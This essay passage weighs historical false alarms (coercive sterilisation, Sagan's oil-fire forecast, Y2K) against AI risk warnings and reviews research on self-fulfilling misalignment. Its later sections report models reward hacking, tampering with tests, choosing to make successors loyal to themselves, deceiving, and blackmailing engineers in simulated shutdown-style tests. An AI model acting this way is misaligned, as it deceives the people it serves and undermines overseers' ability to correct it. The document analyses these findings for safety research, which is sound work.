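India did turn to coercion a few years later. Between 1975 and 1977 Indira Gandhi ruled under a state of emergency, and her government set sterilisation quotas for local officials. Some officials withheld pay or licences from people who refused the operation, and police rounded up men in some villages. Doctors sterilised about eight million people in one year. China introduced its one-child policy around 1980 and enforced it with fines, forced abortions and sterilisations. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traces part of the policy's justification to the missile scientist Song Jian, who borrowed methods from Western studies that predicted a population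 and resource crisis.

India had run a family planning programme since 1952, and American officials were linking food aid to population control before Ehrlich's book came out, so he did not cause these policies single-handedly. He popularised a fear that many officials already shared, and nobody can say how many of the operations would have happened without him. He never accepted that he had raised a false alarm, and in 2009 he and Anne Ehrlich wrote that the book had been too optimistic.

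Even a famine on the scale he feared would not have justified those policies, because better seeds and voluntary contraception could reduce the danger with much less harm. Most of the harm also fell on people who had no say in the decision.

The astronomer Carl Sagan raised a false alarm that did much less harm. He had helped develop the theory of nuclear winter, which holds that smoke from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. In January 1991, as the Gulf War began, he warned that burning Kuwait's oil wells might have a similar but smaller effect and disrupt farming in South Asia. The atmospheric physicist Fred Singer disagreed with him on television, saying rain would soon wash the smoke out of the air.

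Iraqi troops set more than 600 wells on fire. The smoke darkened the sky at noon and cooled the Gulf region by several degrees, but little of it reached the stratosphere, and it did not damage harvests in South Asia. Firefighters put out the last fire that November. Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995).

No government forced anything on its people because of Sagan's warning, and firefighters already had good reasons to hurry. The warning probably did the most harm to the theory of nuclear winter, which critics could now mock. Their case was limited, because a nuclear war would produce far more smoke than the oil fires did and might send it much higher. Similarly, if superintelligence does not arrive by the predicted date, people may also dismiss better-supported warnings about AI and biological weapons.

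### When a danger never arrives

The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, looked like a false alarm to many people. Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900. Engineers warned that payments, power supplies and much else could fail on 1 January 2000. Businesses and governments spent more than $300 billion worldwide on repairs, by one widely quoted estimate. Very little of importance broke, and some people called it a hoax.

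But engineers had found and repaired many programs that would have failed. Successful prevention removes the evidence that it was necessary, which is known as the prevention paradox. Yet some countries that started late and spent little, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. That suggests some of the spending was wasteful, though those countries also benefited from software that suppliers had already corrected for everyone else.

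If AI companies slow down and no catastrophe follows, the same dispute will break out. People who gave the warnings will claim credit, while sceptics will point out that nothing happened. On a smaller scale, it is already unclear whether OpenAI's cautious release of GPT-2 prevented any harm. With Y2K, an engineer could set a test computer's clock forward and watch a program fail. The nearest equivalent for AI is to put a model in a simulated situation and see whether it deceives people or resists a shutdown. Such tests can reveal a fault, but they cannot show how a much more capable model with the same fault would behave.

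### Keeping AI in a few hands

Some AI policies could do harm even if the danger is real. Narayanan and Kapoor, who would rather make society more resilient than keep powerful AI in a few hands, expect restrictions to become harder to enforce. Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year, so governments have to watch more and more people. They also think restrictions concentrate power and make society more fragile. If thousands of products depend on the same few models, a single flaw or break-in can affect them all. And when a restricted model eventually leaks or a criminal builds his own, defenders will have had little practice with anything like it.

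In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) reaches a related conclusion for a different reason. He wants governments to rely mainly on existing laws, amended where necessary, because AI has different uses in medicine, commerce and defence and should not have a single set of rules.

The main reply is that resilience depends on surviving mistakes and learning from them. A bank can refund its customers after a fraud, and a court can punish the company that made the faulty software. Neither remedy would help after a pandemic that killed most people.

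Suppose that each organisation with a dangerous model has a 1% chance per year of letting someone use it for such an attack:

| Who has the model? | Share of attacks that defences stop | Chance of a successful attack in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 organisations | None | 9.6% |
| 1,000 organisations | 99% | 9.5% |
| 10 organisations | 99% | 0.1% |

Strong restrictions and strong defences work about equally well in this example, and combining them works far better than either alone. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the last row, because they think restrictions prevent defences from becoming that good. Someone who shares Bengio's fear of a secretly developed biological weapon would doubt the second row, because there may be no defence that stops 99% of such attacks. The table leaves out what the ten organisations might do with their power.

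Restriction has an advantage when the evidence is unclear, because a government can lift it if it turns out to be unnecessary, whereas nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. That advantage disappears if the few companies with access become powerful enough to keep the restriction in place.

A frightened person may also decide on his own to use violence. In November 2025 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices because it had information that a man previously associated with Stop AI might want to hurt them. Stop AI wants to ban advanced AI because it fears extinction, and says it is committed to non-violence. Even the prospect of extinction would not justify such an attack under the decision rule, because attacking a company's staff would not remove its models or stop its competitors, and so would avoid almost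 no loss. One reported threat is not enough to estimate how often this fear leads to violence or how many people the warnings leave anxious.

### Could the warnings teach AI to misbehave?

Language models learn by predicting text, and much of the text about AI describes machines that deceive or attack people. A model acting as an AI assistant may therefore predict that an AI would deceive people, and then deceive them itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, the Google DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) called for experiments on the effect and for AI companies to act quickly if they confirmed it. He told Transformer, for its article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

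In an early Anthropic experiment, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on invented documents about Claude. One set described Claude as often "reward hacking" (getting a high score without doing what the user wanted), and the other described it as never doing so. The documents contained no examples of the behaviour. In the largest model, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%.

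The researchers then gave a smaller model more realistic post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model how to behave. This training removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviour, such as deception and tampering with tests, though some milder effects remained. The experiment used up to 150 million tokens of text on one subject, far more than any ordinary warning would contribute.

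Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a model from the beginning, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and changed only the text about AI. They then gave the models thousands of imaginary situations with a choice between a safe action and a misaligned one, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the AI itself. That example came from *AI 2027*. For some of the questions, the researchers had also generated training documents about similar situations:

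| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the closest test of whether more warnings would make models worse. The extra documents made up about 1% of the training data but raised misaligned choices by only six percentage points and had no effect on the other questions. After post-training, this model made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. But the increase lasted in versions that received the bad examples only near the end of training.

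The third row is more worrying, because it suggests that text already on the internet does some harm. But the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as text about hostile robots, so the difference can't all be due to warnings. The models were also small, the questions offered only two answers, and the researchers could not afford to repeat the training to see how much the results varied by chance.

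Anthropic has since used the idea to explain why Claude blackmailed engineers in simulated tests. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that the company mainly blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. The technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious, saying that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. It reports that training a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with stories about admirable AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% of tests.

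That improvement does not show that bad stories caused the blackmail, just as aspirin curing a headache does not show that a lack of aspirin caused it. Kutasov and colleagues also think Claude's safety training had a gap, because it consisted mostly of ordinary chats and hardly covered situations in which the model could act on its own. Training on three million tokens of conversations in which the model advised people on ethical dilemmas brought the misbehaviour close to zero. Because developers can fill the gap with so little data, it is a poor reason to ask everyone else to stop discussing the danger.

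Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, makes a similar point about its own scenario. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training shapes a model's values far more than the mass of text it first learns from, and that one more story is "a drop in the ocean". If such stories turned out to matter, companies could leave them out of the training data. The group has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but later research partly supports it.

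*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used documents to train models to follow a charter instead of maximising profit when assigning ships to trade routes. One of the larger models followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of its 8,192 later training examples rewarded profit instead, that figure fell to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. The documents were not about hostile AI, but the result suggests that a little later training can override a large amount of earlier training on documents. That would limit the harm from frightening stories about AI, but it would also make reassuring stories a less reliable remedy.

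Text that isn't about AI may also affect how assistants behave. An assistant could learn treachery from a spy novel, for example. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models on stories about people, and the assistants picked up the characters' preferences even when the stories showed them only through body language.

The clearest case outside an experiment involves safety research, not public warnings. According to Transformer, Anthropic found that Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI during training, probably because it had learned from transcripts of the company's published research. Anthropic had to train the model further to remove the behaviour. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends limiting public discussion only of dangers that are very new, hard to think of or especially catastrophic. Extinction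 is catastrophic, but decades of novels and films have already described murderous machines, so keeping quiet about the danger now would hide very little from a model.
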